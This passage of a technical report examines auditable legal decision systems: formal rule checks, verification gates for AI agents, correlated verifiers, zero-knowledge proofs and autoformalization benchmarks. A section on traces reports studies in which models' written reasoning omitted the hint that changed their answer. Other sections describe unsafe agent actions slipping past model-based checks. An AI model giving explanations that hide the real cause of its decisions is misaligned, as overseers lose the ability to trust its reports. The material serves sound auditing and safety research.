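| "A resident who cares for a disabled relative qualifies." | A person whom this clause accepts and clause 2 excludes | A full-time student who is a carer and has no child |
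| "The supplement is 60 for incomes below 200 and 30 for incomes above 200." | A person who qualifies but has no amount | Anyone with an income of exactly 200 |
| "A recipient with an income above 450 must reapply every month." | A person to whom this clause applies | Nobody, since recipients earn at most 400 |

The first amendment contains a contradiction, the second a gap and the third an unreachable rule. The solver does not determine which outcome the council intended, so the council has to choose whether carers who study should qualify or be excluded. It can make that choice in the text before a caseworker has to guess.

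Real programs have too many conditions for an analyst to write each query by hand. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that generates test cases for Catala programs. The tool runs the program on one case and records which way each condition went. It then gives an SMT solver the same conditions with one of them reversed, and the solver returns a new case that takes a different path. If the first case is Ana, reversing the condition about children produces a childless student, and reversing the one about income produces someone who earns more than 400. The tool repeats this process until it finds no new paths.

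The tool generated hundreds of thousands of test cases, which together covered every branch of the Catala programs for French housing benefits and for Section 132 of the US tax code, which deals with fringe benefits. This is much more thorough than testing a handful of examples from the policy team. However, the generated cases don't include the legally correct answers. Software can detect crashes and conflicts between rules on its own, but someone who knows the law has to examine a case to tell whether the program calculated the wrong amount.

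None of these searches would have found the missing clause in the city's program. Clauses 1 and 2 alone are consistent, cover every resident and contain no dead rules. If the analyst also had a version with clause 3, the solver could compare the two and return a low-income student parent as a case where they differ. An analyst who has only the faulty version can compare it only with the statute.

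### A conflict in the US tax code

*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) applies this kind of search to Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts profit from selling a home. The taxpayer must have owned the property and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years, according to the text quoted in *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022). The exemption is limited to $250,000 for one person and $500,000 for a married couple who both meet the conditions. Someone who has to sell early, for example because of a new job, has a proportionally lower limit.

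The trouble arises when only one spouse meets the two-year test. The statute reduces the limit for one person or for couples, "whichever is applicable", without stating which of them applies. Take a husband who has lived in the house for 30 months and a wife who has lived there for 12. One reading works out a limit for each spouse and adds them:

`$250,000 + ($250,000 × 12/24) = $375,000`

The other reduces the joint limit, using the shorter of the two periods:

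`$500,000 × 12/24 = $250,000`

The same couple could exempt $125,000 more under the first reading. The statute also doesn't say how to combine the spouses' periods. The joint reading gives the full $500,000 if the longer period is used, but $375,000 if the two are averaged, with the husband's counted as 24 months. Averaging removes the conflict because half of $500,000 is $250,000, which makes the two formulas the same.

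The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had already identified the conflict and modelled it in Catala and with Z3. Yadamsuren and colleagues asked whether a language model could find it, and whether a model could help build a Prolog program that did. They gave GPT-4o the text of Section 121 with three prompts, running each once. It missed the conflict when they asked for inconsistencies in general and when they mentioned two rules with different outcomes. It found the conflict only when they quoted the phrase "whichever is applicable" and said it seemed to cause an inconsistency. They also had GPT-4o translate the section into Prolog, but adding those rules to the prompts did not improve the result.

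The researchers then developed this Prolog code further and used GPT-5 to compare it with Lawsky's models. The comparison exposed four serious faults:

- The program contained only one of the two readings, so it had no conflict to find.
- It calculated the proportion from the time spent living in the house, although the statute uses the shortest of three periods.
- It reduced the exemption of people who had passed the two-year test and should have received it in full.
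- It let one spouse's history count for both.

After the researchers corrected these faults, the program showed exactly where the two readings conflicted. In one series, they varied the time since one spouse last used the exemption. At 1 month, the two readings gave $260,417 and $20,833, and at 23 months they gave $489,583 and $479,167. From 24 months onwards, both gave $500,000. The Prolog results showed the same pattern of agreement and disagreement as Lawsky's Z3 model.

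A table like that would help a drafter see exactly which couples the ambiguity affects and how much money is at stake. The study is weaker evidence of how well either system finds conflicts. Yadamsuren and colleagues report a 100% success rate for Prolog and 33% for GPT-4o, but the Prolog program already contained both readings, while GPT-4o had to find them unaided in the first two prompts. The study covered one section and one known conflict, one person scored the answers, and newer models have replaced both models it used. The conflict also no longer affected taxpayers in practice, because federal regulations already adopt the sum of the two individual limits.

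The ambiguity also became visible only because somebody wrote down both readings. In an ordinary Catala program, the coder has to choose an order of priority before the program will give a clear answer. That choice prevents an accidental conflict, but it can also hide a doubtful point of law in the code. An agency that wants drafters or courts to notice the doubt should record the reading it rejected.

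### The trace and the model's stated reasons

The main argument for using formal rules to explain decisions is that the explanation shows what caused the decision. The eight steps of Ana's trace are the computation that produced her grant, so if the solver had not established step 6, it would not have reached step 8. If a language model approves her claim and writes three paragraphs of reasons, they may read just as well, but the model could have reached its answer for some other reason.

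Experiments support this worry. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic inserted hints into multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen a justification that left out what had changed the answer. Both models are now old, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

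In a small example from the Section 121 study, when GPT-4o was given the Prolog rules and did identify the conflict, it never mentioned the provision on adding the spouses' individual limits, although the conflict is between that provision and the joint limit. Its conclusion was right, but its stated reasons did not support it. Yadamsuren and colleagues suspect that the model reacted to the familiar ambiguity of the phrase, but they did not test that explanation.

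Written reasoning can still be useful. On a long calculation, a model may need to write out the intermediate steps to get the answer, in which case the text contributes to the result. A reviewer can also judge written reasons on their merits, as an appeal court judges a lower court's reasons without knowing what the judge was thinking. But in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, the same model produced sound arguments for opposite outcomes on the same case. A reviewer can therefore find the reasons persuasive without learning why this applicant got this outcome and another did not.

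A trace explains a decision only if it comes from the program that made the decision. If an agency keeps a readable formal version of the rules for auditors, but programmers rewrite the rules by hand for the live system, a trace of the formal version explains a different program from the one in use. The French tax system had a version of this problem before Mlang, since a trace of the M code alone would have left out whatever the handwritten C workarounds did. Catala reduces the risk by generating the production code from the reviewed rules.

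A trace can also be too long to read. Eight steps are easy to follow, but a trace through a 10,000-line housing-benefit program could have thousands, most of them routine arithmetic and checks on rules that don't apply. Such a trace is exact, but a claimant could no more read it than the program's source code. Even a specialist may struggle if the lines aren't linked to the statute, as with the published M code. Catala's developers have added a machine-readable output format and a tool for explaining results, which should help an auditor find the relevant part. A claimant would still need the steps selected and condensed. If a language model condenses them, its summary raises the original doubt again, although an auditor can at least compare it with the full trace.

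The trace also cannot explain many disputes, because it starts after the facts have been classified. Step 5 states that Ana has a dependent child, but her daughter might be 19, or might spend half of each week with her father. A person or a model had to decide whether the daughter counts as a "dependent child", and that may be the only difficult legal question in the case. The solver processes a doubtful classification the same way as an obvious one, so the record has to show who classified the fact, on what evidence and under which definition.

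### NormCode: formal connections between informal steps

Many cases consist largely of such classifications, and formal rules for the remainder would not explain much. Guan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NormCode*, propose a language for these workflows that leaves the judgements to language models and formalises the connections between them. A NormCode plan divides the work into small steps and declares what each step may use. One of the paper's examples has this form:

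```
<- summary
    <= summarize the text
    <- raw document
```

The plan is read from the bottom up. The operation "summarize the text" takes the raw document and produces a summary. A later step that receives only the summary cannot access the document.

NormCode separates two kinds of operation. *Semantic* operations call a language model, for example to summarise a letter or judge whether a statement is true. *Syntactic* operations select, group and repeat data, or run a step only if a condition holds, and they always give the same output for the same input. Every step has a number based on its position in the plan, such as 1.2.3, and the system saves each intermediate result. The compiler can write out the plan in plain English, so a housing specialist could review it before it runs.

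This would help an auditor see what information a given step received, which ordinary agent logs often don't show. Suppose Ana's city used one step to summarise her letters and another to decide whether clause 2 excludes her. If the summary left out her daughter, the second step could not recover that fact. The wrong refusal would still happen, but the second step's saved input would show that the summary had omitted the daughter. With a single long prompt containing all her documents, the auditor could see only that the information had been available.

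The formal part of a NormCode plan does not cover what happens inside a model call. A plan might release the payment only if the judgement "the applicant is not excluded" is true. The gate is deterministic, but a language model supplies the true or false value that controls it, and its stated reasons are as open to doubt as any other model's. The plan records that the step received the right letter and returned "false", but it cannot show which part of the letter, if any, led to that result.

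Guan and colleagues list legal reasoning among the fields that need this kind of auditability, but their two demonstrations are in other areas. In one, a NormCode plan added numbers in different bases with 100% accuracy, and in the other, the system ran its own compiler. Unlike a step in addition, a step that decides whether a 19-year-old is a dependent child may not have a definite answer.

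## Deterministic verification: what a fixed check can guarantee

The gate in a NormCode plan tests only whether a model's judgement came back as "true". A stronger gate would test the decision itself against the rules and the facts. *Deterministic verification* does this with a fixed procedure that always returns the same verdict on the same record. In outline:

`check(facts, rules, decision) = accept, reject or undetermined`

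The undetermined verdict is for files with gaps. The check considers every way of filling the gaps. It accepts the decision if the rules support it every time and rejects it if they never do. Otherwise it returns "undetermined", and an official has to ask for the missing fact. With all three clauses of the rent supplement in place, the check would give these results:

| Recorded facts | Proposed decision | Verdict |
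|---|---|---|
| Income 380, student, one child | Refuse | Reject |
| Income 380, student, nothing about children | Refuse | Undetermined |
| Income 900, student, nothing about children | Refuse | Accept |
| Income 380, not a student, nothing about children | Grant | Accept |

The city can settle the last two claims without asking about children, because the answer would not change either outcome.

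### Soundness and completeness

A check is *sound* if every decision it accepts follows from the coded rules and the recorded facts. It is *complete* if it accepts every decision that follows from them. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a check that accepts nothing is sound and a check that accepts everything is complete.

The rent-supplement check can be both sound and complete because it only has to work through eight combinations of conditions. With thousands of interacting rules, a solver may run out of time on some cases. The check should then return "undetermined" rather than an unproven answer. This makes it less complete and gives officials more work, but it remains sound.

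Soundness and completeness are defined without reference to the law. If the coded rules lack clause 3, they require Ana's refusal, and a sound and complete check will accept it.

### Three arrangements and what each one guarantees

An agency can put fixed rules at different points in the process, and the guarantee changes accordingly:

| Arrangement | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A rule engine decides | Every decision follows from the coded rules and the recorded facts | The engine works correctly, the rules match the law, and the facts are true |
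| A model decides and a check gates the result | No decision takes effect if it breaks a rule in the check | The check is sound, nothing bypasses it, its rules match the law, and the facts are true |
| A model translates and a solver decides | The outcome follows from the translated rules and facts | The translation preserves the meaning, the solver works correctly, and the original documents are true |

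A gate adds little if the rules allow only one outcome, because a rule engine could make the decision without the model. It is more useful where the law limits the outcome but allows more than one. Suppose Ana's city can also give residents in hardship a grant of up to 500. A check can reject a grant of 600, but it will accept both 50 and 500, so two people in the same hardship could receive very different amounts.

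Somebody also has to decide which actions go through the gate. Salfeld-Nebgen, whose design puts such a gate in front of AI agents, leaves the organisation to decide both this and whether the policy is right.

The facts can change between the check and the action. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small database service. In 36 trials, another program altered the data between the last check and the action. Every method that relied only on language models to check the evidence beforehand let through the same 12 unsafe actions. A rule-based check that covered some of the conditions, run as a separate step before the action, let through 16. Repeating the whole check inside the database transaction that carried out the action ensured that nothing could change in between. This method let through no unsafe actions in 216 trials,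 including those 36. A benefits agency could do the same when it releases a payment, if its own database holds all the relevant facts.

When a model translates the statute and the facts for a solver, the model may settle the hardest legal question, such as whether Ana's daughter counts as a dependent child, before the solver runs. Lawyers can review the translation of the statute once, before anyone applies. But the model has to translate the facts of each new claim, so an agency also needs a way to check those translations.

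### An audit of investment advice

The gated arrangement can be tested on investment advice, a field with exact rules. In *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026) asked two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, how to invest small amounts of cash. They wrote their check as `evaluate(contract, scenario, action)`, where the contract is a list of exact tests, such as whether the orders cost more than the available cash or include a share that the client already owns and may not buy again.

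The broker charges $2.50 for every $1,000 or part of $1,000 in an order. A client with $900 would pay $2.50 for a single order but $5 for two orders of $450, so one test rejects the split. Another rejects any order below $250, because the fee would exceed 1% of the order.

The researchers wrote 24 difficult scenarios, with cash amounts close to the points where the fee changes, and ran each three times with three versions of the prompt. The table gives the share of runs that passed every test:

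| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60% | 53% |
| Rules stated in words | 58% | 57% |
| Arithmetic already done by code | 100% | 99% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-5.5 made only arithmetic errors: 29 splits that raised the fee and 18 orders below the minimum. Opus 4.8 failed mostly by giving no amounts, in 30 of its 72 runs. Barbieri and colleagues conclude that most of the failures came from computation rather than judgement.

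The conclusion is sound for GPT-5.5 on these tests. It fits Opus 4.8 less well, although that model stopped abstaining once code supplied the arithmetic. The design also favoured this result, because the researchers chose scenarios that require difficult arithmetic and every test in the contract has a computable answer. A foolish investment that kept within the limits would therefore have passed. The lesson for a benefits agency is to let ordinary code calculate amounts and dates, even if a model handles the rest of the claim.

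The study also casts doubt on the common practice of evaluating models by comparing their answers with a reference. In a larger set of 120 scenarios, it used scripted advisers instead of models. One adviser closely copied the reference portfolio's choice of shares but split the orders badly. In 42% of its runs, it chose the same shares as the reference and still broke a rule. Similarly, an agency that compared only "granted" or "refused" with past decisions could miss wrong payment amounts.

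### Safety properties and hyperproperties

Computer scientists would call the gate's guarantee a *safety property*, but the term has a narrower meaning than it does in ordinary speech. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, describe a run of a program as a sequence of states. A property is a set of permitted runs. It is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the violation. In symbols, where P is the property and σ is a run:

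`if σ is not in P, then for some i and every β, σ_i β is not in P`

Here `σ_i` is the run up to step i, and `β` is any possible continuation. "The program never pays a claim that the check has not accepted" is a safety property, because once the program makes such a payment, the run has broken the rule, whatever happens next. A gate can enforce this property by stopping the program just before the payment.

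By contrast, no finite record can prove a violation of "every claim eventually gets a decision", because however long Ana has waited, a decision could still arrive tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider call this a *liveness property*. A gate that blocks every claim satisfies the safety property but leaves everybody without a decision. A legal deadline helps because "every claim gets a decision within 28 days" is a safety property that an auditor can test from the log.

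Determinism does not fit either definition. Take a run to be the processing of one claim. A record of Ana's refusal cannot show whether the program would have refused her a second time, because determinism concerns how two runs compare. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced the term *hyperproperty* for requirements on a whole set of runs. One of their examples is *observational determinism*, which comes from computer security. It requires a system to look deterministic to a user who is not cleared to see its secrets. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes it as follows:

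`∀π. ∀π'. (l_π ↔ l_π') → G (o_π ↔ o_π')`

If any two runs π and π' have the same public inputs `l`, their outputs `o` must match at every step (`G` means "always"). The secret inputs may differ, but they must not affect what the user sees.

The same formula can express the legal principle of treating like cases alike. Here `l` stands for the legally relevant facts, such as income, studies and children, and names and writing style replace the secrets. The formula then requires any two applicants with the same relevant facts to get the same outcome. A violation consists of two runs, for example one that approves Ana's application and one that refuses Ben's, although their relevant facts are the same.

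Clarkson and Schneider prove that an analyst can reduce a requirement of this kind to an ordinary safety property by running copies of the system side by side. An auditor could give two copies of the city's program the same relevant facts with different names and check whether the outcomes differ. The auditor may be able to use software to prove that a small rule program never produces such a difference, but can usually only test a sample of inputs to a language model.

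These guarantees do not make a program safe in the everyday sense of preventing harm. The program without clause 3 follows its coded rules and treats like cases alike, but it wrongly refuses every low-income student parent.

### What a check does to 10,000 decisions

Suppose a model decides 10,000 claims and gets 5% of them wrong in law. A check flags 90% of the wrong decisions for an official to review, along with 2% of the correct ones:

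| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 9,310 | 190 | 9,500 |
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 9,360 | 640 | 10,000 |

The error rate among accepted decisions is about 0.5% (50 of 9,360), roughly a tenth of the original rate. Achieving this requires reviewing 640 decisions, about 30% of which were right.

If the model improves, a smaller share of the reviews will find an error. With an error rate of 0.5%, the same check would flag 45 wrong decisions and 199 correct ones, so more than 80% of the flags would be false alarms. Officials who see mostly false alarms may start to approve every flagged decision.

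A sound check accepts no decision that breaks its own rules, so the 50 errors it lets through must come from false facts or from coded rules that do not match the law. Whether a second check would help depends on where the errors come from. A second check that caught 90% of them would leave 5, but if all 50 are refusals of student parents, a second check that also lacks clause 3 would catch none.

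### Errors that the decider and the checker share

Engineers call this a *common-mode* failure, meaning that one cause defeats several safeguards at once. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a project that compared two public satellite catalogues and counted the objects on which they disagreed about whether the object was still in orbit. Two programs, written in different languages and with different data structures, both counted 932, but the right figure was about 220.

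Both programs imported the same list of status codes that meant "gone" and treated every other code, including "docked", as "in orbit". One catalogue's record of the Gemini 8 spacecraft ended when it docked with another vehicle, while the other catalogue recorded its later landing. Both programs counted the two entries as a contradiction, although they described different moments of the same mission.

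Returning "undetermined" for unlisted codes would have prevented most of the errors. Rovai calculates that a program that did this would have found 208 disagreements, and a later check of each object's history confirmed all 208. The program would have missed a few real disagreements.

Rovai then asked three Claude models to write an independent check of the faulty count. Of the 75 programs they produced, 72 returned the wrong figure, 932. The prompt included the catalogue's definitions of the codes in 30 of the trials, and 29 of those programs still gave the wrong figure. Some explained the codes correctly in their comments but misused them in the lines below. One of the 75 programs exposed the fault by stopping and listing the codes that nobody had classified. This was one task with one family of models, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, an agency should not assume that a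 check is independent just because the prompt asked for independence.

Separate teams of human programmers don't fully solve the problem either. Rovai cites 1980s research that found that programs written separately from the same specification tend to fail on the same inputs. If both city teams work from the old policy manual, neither will code clause 3.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how quickly extra checks lose their value when an answer must pass a series of checks by similar language models. In one example, half the original answers are right, each check catches 70% of errors on average, and the verdicts of two checks on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be right. With the correlation, the figure is 95.3%, an error rate about 20 times as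 high. The errors that survive the early checks are mostly ones that such checks are bad at catching, so each later check catches a smaller share of the errors that remain.

Some errors may get past every check of a given type, which limits accuracy however many of those checks are run. Suppose 40 of the city's 500 wrong decisions are of this sort. Even if the checks catch every other error and raise no false alarms, only 9,500 of the 9,540 accepted decisions, or 99.6%, will be right. A deterministic check is the extreme case, since running it again on the same record catches nothing new.

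Independent evidence can help more than a different checker. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, AI agents proposed changes to simulated computer systems, and two further model calls had to approve each change. Some of the data was out of date. The table shows how often both calls approved a proposal that was in fact unsafe:

| | Both calls read the same source | One call read an independent source |
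|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Adding a second source reduced wrong approvals by about 40 percentage points, compared with about 11 for adding a second model. For Ana's claim, an enrolment list from the college would probably be a better safeguard than having a second model read the same letter. The size of the effect is uncertain because the checking models were small, with about 4 billion parameters, and the advantage disappeared in a separate test on financial documents, where the models judged the evidence poorly. A second source also helped much less when all the sources were out of date.

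### Procedural regularity and zero-knowledge proofs

A check persuades an outsider only if the outsider can run it or trusts whoever did. Tax authorities often cannot publish the rules they use to select returns for audit, and no agency can publish its case files. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose a way to prove that an agency followed a secret rule. Their goal is *procedural regularity*, which means that the agency applies the same procedure to everyone and did not design it to disadvantage a particular person. They break it down into four assurances:

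- The agency used the same rule for every decision.
- It settled and recorded the rule before it knew whom the decisions would concern.
- The rule and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random choice that the procedure needs.

The method starts with a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. The agency publishes a short string of data computed from the rule. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the agency cannot later produce a different rule that matches it. The agency can make a commitment by hashing the rule together with a long random number, much as the city could hide easily guessed values in its log.

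The second tool is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Suppose Ana's city uses a secret rule to select claims for an income check:

1. In January, the city publishes commitment A to the rule.
2. In March, the city applies the rule to Ana's claim. It publishes commitment B to her facts and commitment C to the result.
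3. It also publishes a proof that the rule in A, applied to the facts in B, gives the result in C.
4. Anyone can verify the proof without learning the rule, the facts or the result.
5. If Ana challenges the selection, a court can order the city to reveal the rule and the facts, and confirm that they match the commitments.

If the city uses commitment A for every claim, the proofs also show that it applied the same rule to everyone. A hash chain could show that nobody altered the record of Ana's selection, but not that the selection followed the rule.

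Random selection needs an extra safeguard because an official could rerun a lottery until the preferred names came up. Kroll and colleagues use the US diversity visa lottery as their example. They propose computing all of the software's random choices from one recorded seed that no interested party controls, so that others can replay the draw.

In the Houston case, such a proof might have let SAS show, without disclosing its code, that it had calculated every teacher's score by the same method. The teachers would still have needed to check the pupil data, because a proof can be valid even if its inputs are false. Kroll and colleagues also acknowledge that a proof does not establish that the rule itself is lawful.

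### What the proofs cost

Kroll and colleagues warned in 2017 that their methods could be inefficient for some uses, but the cost has since fallen sharply. Much of the recent evidence comes from Ethereum, a public blockchain that processes transactions in batches called blocks. Its developers want a proof that each block follows the rules. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, a post for the Ethereum Foundation, Kadianakis (2025) reported that the time to prove a block had dropped from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and that the cost had fallen by a factor of 45.

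*Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (Sun, 2026) reports that by April 2026, proving a block took an average of 4.4 seconds and cost about one cent on 16 graphics processors. The developer, Axiom, reports an average of 5.0 seconds for the next version on four processors. Applying three clauses to a claim takes far less computation than processing a block. At these prices, separate proofs for 10,000 rent-supplement decisions would probably cost less than $100 in computing, although the city would also have to pay specialists to build the system. Proving that a large language model produced a particular output would cost much more, because the model does far more arithmetic than a rule program.

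Security is now a bigger concern than speed. Many of these proof systems rely on mathematical conjectures, some of which researchers have recently disproved. Kadianakis gives the example of a system with an advertised strength of 100 bits that might really have 80, which would make an attack about a million times easier (2^20). A proof system, too, is called sound if it accepts no proof of a false statement. If an attacker can forge proofs, the city's published evidence is worthless, and nobody may notice. Kadianakis set the end of 2026 as the deadline for Ethereum's proof systems to reach 128 bits without relying on unproven conjectures.

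### The safety argument

Supporters of auditable systems often describe auditability as a safety feature, in the everyday sense of reducing harm. The argument goes like this:

1. Any system that decides many legal cases will make errors.
2. Errors do less harm if somebody finds and corrects them.
3. To find errors, people must be able to reconstruct decisions.
4. Records, reproducible outputs and formal rules make it possible to reconstruct decisions.
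5. Therefore, records, reproducible outputs and formal rules reduce harm.

Correcting errors early can make a large difference. If the missing clause leads to 20 wrong refusals a week, finding it after 10 weeks instead of 100 spares 1,800 people a wrong refusal. Determinism helps here because one confirmed error leads staff to all the others. The city can fix a single rule and use its records to find everyone it owes money. If a model made the same number of errors at random, staff might have to review every file.

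Finding an error does not correct it, as the long wait for a fair replacement for Idaho's Medicaid budget tool shows. Software cannot give an agency the authority, money or willingness it needs to correct errors.

Some errors can be found without reconstructing decisions. Tests on invented cases can expose a missing clause, and complaints or comparisons of refusal rates between groups can reveal other errors. Reconstruction is still essential for establishing what happened to a particular person and who else suffered the same error.

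The argument's largest gap is that an auditor can reconstruct a decision without recognising that it is wrong. An auditor who checks Ana's refusal only against the coded rules will consider it correct, however well the city recorded it. The argument must therefore also assume that somebody competent compares those rules with the law. Without that comparison, an agency can apply an unlawful rule consistently for years, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

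A successful check may even discourage people from making that comparison. Rovai's two programs took over an hour to run and ended with the message "ALL CROSS-CHECKS AGREE", which gave the published figures more credibility than they deserved. The errors were found on a second pass through the data, which took place only because the results seemed thin.

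## Language models that translate law into formal rules: test results

Writing legal rules as code by hand is slow. Direct File, the US tax agency's free filing system, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build, according to *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026). Language models might do much of this work through *autoformalization*, the automatic translation of ordinary text into a formal language that a solver or another program can run.

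A model can translate the rules, the facts or both. For the rent supplement, it would turn the three clauses into a program once, but it would have to turn letters and payslips into entries such as `dependent_child(ana)` for every applicant. In some of the best-known experiments, people had already coded the rules by hand, so the results show how well a model translates facts but give little evidence of whether it could code a statute.

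### One hundred tax cases

Much of the evidence comes from the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA), a public test from 2020. It contains 376 invented cases and nine sections of the US tax code, which its creators edited to remove ambiguity. The task is to decide whether a provision applies in 276 of the cases and to calculate how much tax somebody owes in the other 100. The creators also translated every section and case into Prolog by hand, so a solver can compute the right answers.

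Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, compared three ways of answering the 100 tax questions:

- For a direct answer, the model reads the statutes and the case, then states the tax.
- For a full translation, the model reads the same text and writes a Prolog program with the rules and facts it needs. If the program fails to run, or takes more than ten seconds, the system abstains, which means that it gives no answer.
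- With hand-coded statutes, the model translates only the facts. It also sees the Prolog versions of the five most similar cases, which another model picks from the remaining 99.

An answer counted as right if it matched the true tax to the nearest dollar. The researchers also tried accepting an answer only when two runs agreed. GPT-5 produced these results:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Break-even price |
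|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| Two direct answers that agree | 73 | 9 | 18 | $218.64 |
| Full translation | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| Translated facts, hand-coded statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| Two translations of the facts that agree, hand-coded statutes | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

GPT-5 did best when people had already translated the statutes into formal rules. When it had to translate the statutes itself, it got fewer cases right than when it answered directly. The older model o3 did better with full translation, getting 75 cases right compared with 56 when it answered directly. Newer models have replaced both.

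### What an abstention is worth

The last column of the table is the lowest price at which a company could sell the service without losing money, if it paid for the system's mistakes. Jurayj and colleagues charge each case as follows and take the average:

- If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the excess.
- If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the true amount, whichever is larger, the cost is 20% of the shortfall. This is the US penalty for a substantial understatement.
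- If it abstains, the cost is $270, the average amount an American spends on filing.
- Otherwise, the cost is zero.

With hand-coded statutes, GPT-5's five abstentions cost $1,350 and its nine errors cost $228, for a total of $1,578, or $15.78 a case. When it answered directly, its 24 errors cost $29,911, or about $299 a case. Refusing every case would cost $270 a case, so by this measure the direct answers were worse than using no system, even though 76% of them were right. That comparison is uncertain because a few very large errors account for much of the cost and the margin of error is $288 a case.

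The size of the errors can matter more than their number. GPT-4.1 with hand-coded statutes got 87 cases right and 8 wrong, slightly better than GPT-5, but its break-even price was $247.99.

The researchers attribute the $15.78 cost to the method that requires two matching translations, but their results table lists $29.28 for that method and $15.78 for a single translation. The second translation reduced wrong answers from nine to six, but the total cost of errors stayed at $228. The five extra abstentions added $13.50 per case.

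The formula assigns no cost to a modest understatement, although the taxpayer would still owe the money. A public agency would need different costs but could use the same reasoning. Suppose an official's review costs Ana's city 40 and a wrong refusal costs a resident 1,000. If the official would decide the case correctly, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong refusal is above 4% (40 divided by 1,000).

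The city can apply that threshold only if it knows which claims are risky. In these tests, the system abstained when a program failed or two runs disagreed, but neither is a reliable sign that a fact is missing. For example, a Prolog program with no information about Ana's child runs without error and rejects her claim.

### Familiar cases with new numbers

By 2026, models had had years to learn SARA's questions from the internet. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested for this with a quiz. They showed a model several versions of a SARA case that differed only in a few synonyms, and asked it to pick the original wording. Some models favour certain positions in a list, so the researchers first ran the quiz without the original to find the positions each model tended to avoid. They then put the original there and corrected the score for chance:

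`κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)`

Here `p_o` is how often the model picks the original, and `p_e` is how often it picks that position when the original is absent. If `p_o` is 91% and `p_e` is 10%, κ is 0.90.

Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90%, GPT-5.2 at least 64% and GPT-4o about 25%. Models with higher scores tended to do better when they answered SARA's yes-or-no questions directly. This doesn't prove they had memorised the answers, because a stronger model might be better both at law and at spotting which sentence sounds most natural.

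A more direct test is to change the numbers. The researchers altered amounts in the statutes, such as thresholds, and varied the amounts in the cases by up to 30%. They made the same changes in the Prolog versions and used the solver to compute new answers. These are the averages for the twelve models they tested:

| Question | Method | Original | Cases and statutes altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, with a calculation | Direct answer | 93% | 78% |
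| Yes or no, with a calculation | Translated facts, hand-coded statutes | 94% | 92% |
| Amount of tax | Direct answer | 58% | 50% |
| Amount of tax | Translated facts, hand-coded statutes | 83% | 80% |

On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 96% to 70% when it answered directly, but only from 96% to 93% when it translated the facts. Even with translation, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92% to 80% on the same questions, and o4-mini's fell from 85% to 70% on the amount of tax.

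Memorisation probably explains part of the drop in direct answers, but the altered questions may also have been harder. In some sets, the false claims were only 1% to 5% away from the right amount, so a small arithmetic error could change the answer.

The comparison also favours translation, because a model that answered directly had to read and apply the new thresholds, while a model that translated the facts could rely on a program that Kordjamshidi and colleagues had already updated. They never asked a model to code the altered statutes.

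Models can also make mistakes when translating the facts. In SARA's notation, each event has an "agent" and a "patient". The employer is the patient of a job, because the employee does the work, but the agent of a wage payment. If a model reverses these roles, its program still runs without an error message but credits the wages to the wrong party. Across all yes-or-no questions, including those that need no calculation, all twelve models did better answering directly than translating.

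The study's summary of earlier work can mislead readers about GPT-5's results with hand-coded statutes. The summary gives 50 right answers and 2 wrong ones, but those figures come from a method that required a full translation and a translation of the facts to agree. With hand-coded statutes alone, GPT-5 got 86 right and 9 wrong.

### Exceptions to exceptions

SARA's creators edited its statutes for clarity, but real laws often contain exceptions to exceptions, like the clause that exempts student parents. Simpson, Kozak and Doake tested models on longer chains of exceptions in *Confidently Wrong* (2026). They work with Aethis, which makes the product they tested. The product uses a language model to write rules from legal text and an SMT solver to apply them.

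One test uses an invented law for spacecraft crews. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with at least 1,000 hours is always exempt. As a formula:

`ready = (hours ≥ 500 and licence) or (age ≥ 60 and not orbital) or hours ≥ 1000`

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore meets the requirement, but Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this person in all three runs. In March 2026, it answered 61 of 68 spacecraft cases correctly. The researchers ran the seven failed cases ten more times each and got no right answers, so a majority vote across runs would not have helped.

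They also told the model to evaluate each exemption independently. Wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly accepted 20 applicants, and its score dropped to 44 of 68. Afane and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they told GPT-5.2 not to decide incomplete claims.

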